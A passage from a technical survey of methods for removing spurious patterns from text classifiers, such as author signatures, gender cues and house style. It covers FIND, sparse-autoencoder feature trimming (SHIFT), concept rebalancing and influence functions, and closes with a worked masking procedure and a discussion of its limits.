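| Abusive or not | F-score | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The crowd's choices made the bias worse on abusive language. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. Workers reasonably judged these relevant to abuse, so they left the features on. The strict annotator switched off every feature whose word cloud contained gendered words, which reduced the bias but lowered the F-score by 4 points. A feature that responds to both a signature and talk of headaches would create the same dilemma.

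The third experiment is the most relevant to memorised text. The researchers removed headers and signatures from newsgroup posts, then trained networks to separate atheist posts from Christian ones. Names such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider" were still prominent in the word clouds for atheism. Following the crowd's votes, the researchers switched off an average of 14.3 of the 30 features. The F-score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the religion web pages. Most of the improvement was on atheist pages, where the score rose by about 15 points from 0.567.

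There was less to correct in a companion test on clothing reviews. The crowd rejected six features, including one that responded to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". The F-score on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

Three repairs therefore have results on both newsgroup posts and the religion web pages:

| Repair | Measure | Newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
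| Researchers deleted words (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Accuracy | 94.0% → 88.6% | 57.3% → 69.0% |
| Researchers dropped posts (GrASP) | Accuracy | 81.0% → 80.0% | 67.4% → 72.5% |
| Crowd switched off features (FIND) | F-score | 85.3% → 82.8% | 73.1% → 79.9% |

All three lost accuracy on familiar posts but gained more on unfamiliar pages. We can't rank them from the table because the classifiers and initial cleaning differed, and the classes also differed for GrASP.

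FIND would be laborious on a larger model. At ten judgements per feature, a network with 30 features requires 300 judgements, but BERT's smaller standard version has 768 features before its final layer and would require 7,680. A single feature may also respond to several unrelated patterns, and switching it off removes them all.

### The sparse-autoencoder version

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such patterns. Marks, Rager and colleagues used them in SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method described in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

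SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate each autoencoder feature's effect on the classifier by m(x with feature a set to zero) − m(x), where m is the classifier's loss on text x. A gradient approximation makes this affordable for thousands of features.
2. Read the passages that activate each influential feature most strongly, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
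4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data with those features still off.

In the first step, the researchers found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group (profession) |
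|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 single neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This result is impressive because SHIFT almost matched training on balanced data without using a single biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Deep feature reweighting, by contrast, needs texts in which the pattern would predict the wrong label. The neurons in the second row had an advantage, because the researchers chose them using the balanced data.

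SHIFT is less certain to work on a signature. Marks and colleagues had created the link with gender themselves, so they knew what to look for. They also interpreted the features by reading passages from a large general collection, where gender comes up often but Gordon Banks's signature may not appear at all. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and switching off features would not remove any part of a pattern in that remainder.

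*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) addresses rare concepts with specialised autoencoders. Using them with SHIFT on the same biographies increased worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. Another follow-up, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), automates the choice of features by training a second classifier to predict the spurious signal and removing the features that matter most to it. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the usual score for such tests:

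(A_removed − A_original)/(A_balanced − A_original),

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data. For SHIFT without retraining this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

More recent work has mostly used the biographies to compare ways of training autoencoders or finding features. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better scores than a standard autoencoder on Pythia-160M. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matches or slightly exceeds SHIFT's profession accuracy and uses less computation to search for influential features. In both papers, the researchers already knew that gender was the signal to remove.

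Concept bottleneck classifiers seem well suited to this kind of repair because their concepts already have names. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a procedure in which an expert rejects concepts and the developer retrains the classifier to match. But *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which builds concept layers into text models, leaves it to future work to let users suppress a concept directly.

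### Rebalancing a concept

A developer can also change how often a pattern appears with each label, without changing the classifier's design. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* for broad concepts such as food in restaurant reviews and music in film reviews. They used ChatGPT to mark which texts contained each concept. On one concept that people had already labelled, its answers were 90.4% accurate, close to the 92.9% average agreement among human annotators.

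For two labels, their measure of bias is

[A(1, c) − A(1, no c)] − [A(0, c) − A(0, no c)],

where A(1, c) is the accuracy, in percent, on positive texts that contain concept c. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of positive reviews that mention music and 91% of those that don't. For negative reviews, the figures are 83% and 91%. The bias is then 4 − (−8) = 12 points, although the average accuracy for the two labels is only two points lower when music appears. A DistilBERT classifier of IMDB reviews had almost exactly this bias for music, 12.07 points.

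The researchers tried three repairs on eight concepts for which DistilBERT had a bias of more than one point:

| Training data | Average size of bias (points) | Bias for shoe colour (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Surplus texts removed | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| New texts added | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Ten words per concept masked | 4.4 | 5.9 |

ChatGPT made the new texts by inserting the concept into reviews with the under-represented label. For example, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to an unfavourable review of a zoo. Adding these texts gave the lowest average bias, and average accuracy on texts with the concept rose from 79.2% to 80.4%. Masking worked poorly because people can refer to colour or food in far more than ten ways. Results for shoe colour got worse under every repair, which is a reason to measure each concept separately.

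A signature is easier to handle because its wording is fixed. A program can mask all of it, or rebalance the data by pasting exact copies into posts from other groups. Zhou and colleagues needed a language model to write their additions, which could introduce a new pattern. If ChatGPT writes most of the unfavourable sentences about food, the classifier may learn to associate ChatGPT's style with an unfavourable label.

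### Finding the responsible training examples

The influence scores behind training-feature attribution can also guide a repair. They usually come from influence functions, with the formula

I = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train),

where each ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example and H describes how the total training loss curves around the learned weights. In principle, a developer could use the scores to find the posts that taught a classifier a signature, then relabel them or give them less weight.

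In *CLIF*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied influence functions to concept bottleneck classifiers. They gave 100 randomly chosen training examples plainly wrong labels, then set those examples' weights to zero. On CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews with 1,755 training texts, the BERT version's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 68.78% with the wrong labels and returned to 71.29% once the weights were zero. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 85.17% to 83.02% and recovered to 85.13%.

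Sun and colleagues conclude that influence functions can identify misleading examples without full retraining. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they already knew which 100 labels they had corrupted. A convincing test would have the method find those examples among all 1,755. In a separate analysis, changing the labels of the three most harmful examples made their influence less negative. On CEBaB, the worst example's influence went from −25.39 to −19.71.

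A more basic difficulty with memorised patterns is that the labels are usually right. A medical post with Banks's signature is medical, so relabelling it would introduce an error. It probably also looks helpful by this measure, since it lowers the loss on his other posts in the test set. To expose the problem, the developer would have to calculate influence on a motorcycling post with his signature pasted in. The medical posts he signed should then appear harmful.

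In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues trace a direction in the activations, rather than a single output, back to the training data. They do this partly because standard influence functions often favour training examples that share wording with the test text. This bias makes it harder to find the source of a general behaviour, but it could help to find copies of a signature.

### A worked procedure for one signature

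Suppose a developer has confirmed that a newsgroup classifier relies on Banks's signature. The following procedure combines the methods above, but no study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Find all copies.** Search for a distinctive phrase such as "chastity of the intellect", ignoring capitals, line breaks and symbols at the start of lines. Then search separately for his name and e-mail address, which also appear when other people quote him. Count the matches in each newsgroup.
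2. **Mask them in every class.** Delete the whole passage wherever it occurs, including in replies and in other newsgroups. A placeholder is risky. If 55 of the 60 posts with the signature are medical, replacing it with "[signature]" creates a new word that predicts medicine 92% of the time. A placeholder is safer if it replaces every author's signature, but even then some groups may have more signed posts than others.
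3. **Split by author.** Put all of Banks's posts in either the training set or the test set, and do the same for every other author. In a random split, a classifier can still gain from recognising his favourite expressions. Keep replies that quote him on the same side where possible.
4. **Retrain.** Use the original settings and several random starting points. Train a control as well, on texts from which a program has deleted the same number of words at random, to separate the effect of losing the signature from the effect of losing text.
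5. **Explain again.** Run the same explanation method on the new classifier and look for words or features that have become more important. Repeat the signature swap on unmasked posts, since the posts that the classifier meets in use will still have signatures.

Comparing the old and new classifiers on two kinds of test helps to interpret the result:

| Score on familiar authors | Score on new authors or outside texts | Likely reason |
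|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises or stays the same | The classifier has lost a shortcut |
| Falls | Falls | The cleaning removed useful text |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Another pattern has taken over, or the signature mattered little |

A developer who repeats the procedure should not look at the outside texts until the end. Otherwise, they will gradually choose deletions that suit those texts. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this by not telling participants about the web pages.

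### The next pattern takes over

Removing the strongest pattern lets a classifier learn weaker ones that previously did little to reduce its error. In the newsgroup data, a post with "Posting" has a 99.1% probability of being atheist. Suppose "keith" appears in 50 atheist posts, all of which also contain "Posting". Once a logistic regression classifier has learned the header word, each of those posts pushes the weight of "keith" up by only 0.009, for a total of about 0.4. If the developer deletes "Posting", the predicted probability for these posts drops to the overall atheist share of 44.5%. Each post then pushes the weight up by 0.555, for a total of about 28.

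An explanation that shows no spurious patterns before the repair may therefore show some afterwards. It makes sense to remove related patterns together, such as all headers, signatures and attribution lines, instead of waiting for each to appear.

### Useful evidence goes too

Any deletion rule can remove something that a competent reader would use, as the scikit-learn filters do with subject lines. After heavy stripping, some newsgroup posts are too short for a person to identify the group. If a classifier labels such a post correctly, it must do so by chance or through another spurious pattern.

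The fall in the test score doesn't measure how much useful evidence was lost. FIND's drop from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts could come entirely from losing names, or partly from losing features about religion. The higher score on web pages shows only that the gains outweighed the losses there. Switching features back on one at a time would help separate the effect of losing names from that of losing features about religion.

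### When there is no string to delete

The procedure above needs a specific passage to search for, so it can't remove the house style in the ISOT collection, which is spread throughout the articles. Rebalancing isn't possible either, because no publisher in the collection has both real and fake articles. A language model could rewrite the fake articles in the style of Reuters, but the classifier might then learn to recognise the rewriting.

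SHIFT and FIND don't require such articles, so in principle a developer could use them to switch off features that respond to style. Neither has been tested on a pattern this diffuse. A person would have to decide whether a feature for attributed statements reflects Reuters's house style or careful reporting, and couldn't tell from the training data. Collecting real and fake articles from the same publishers would address the cause directly.
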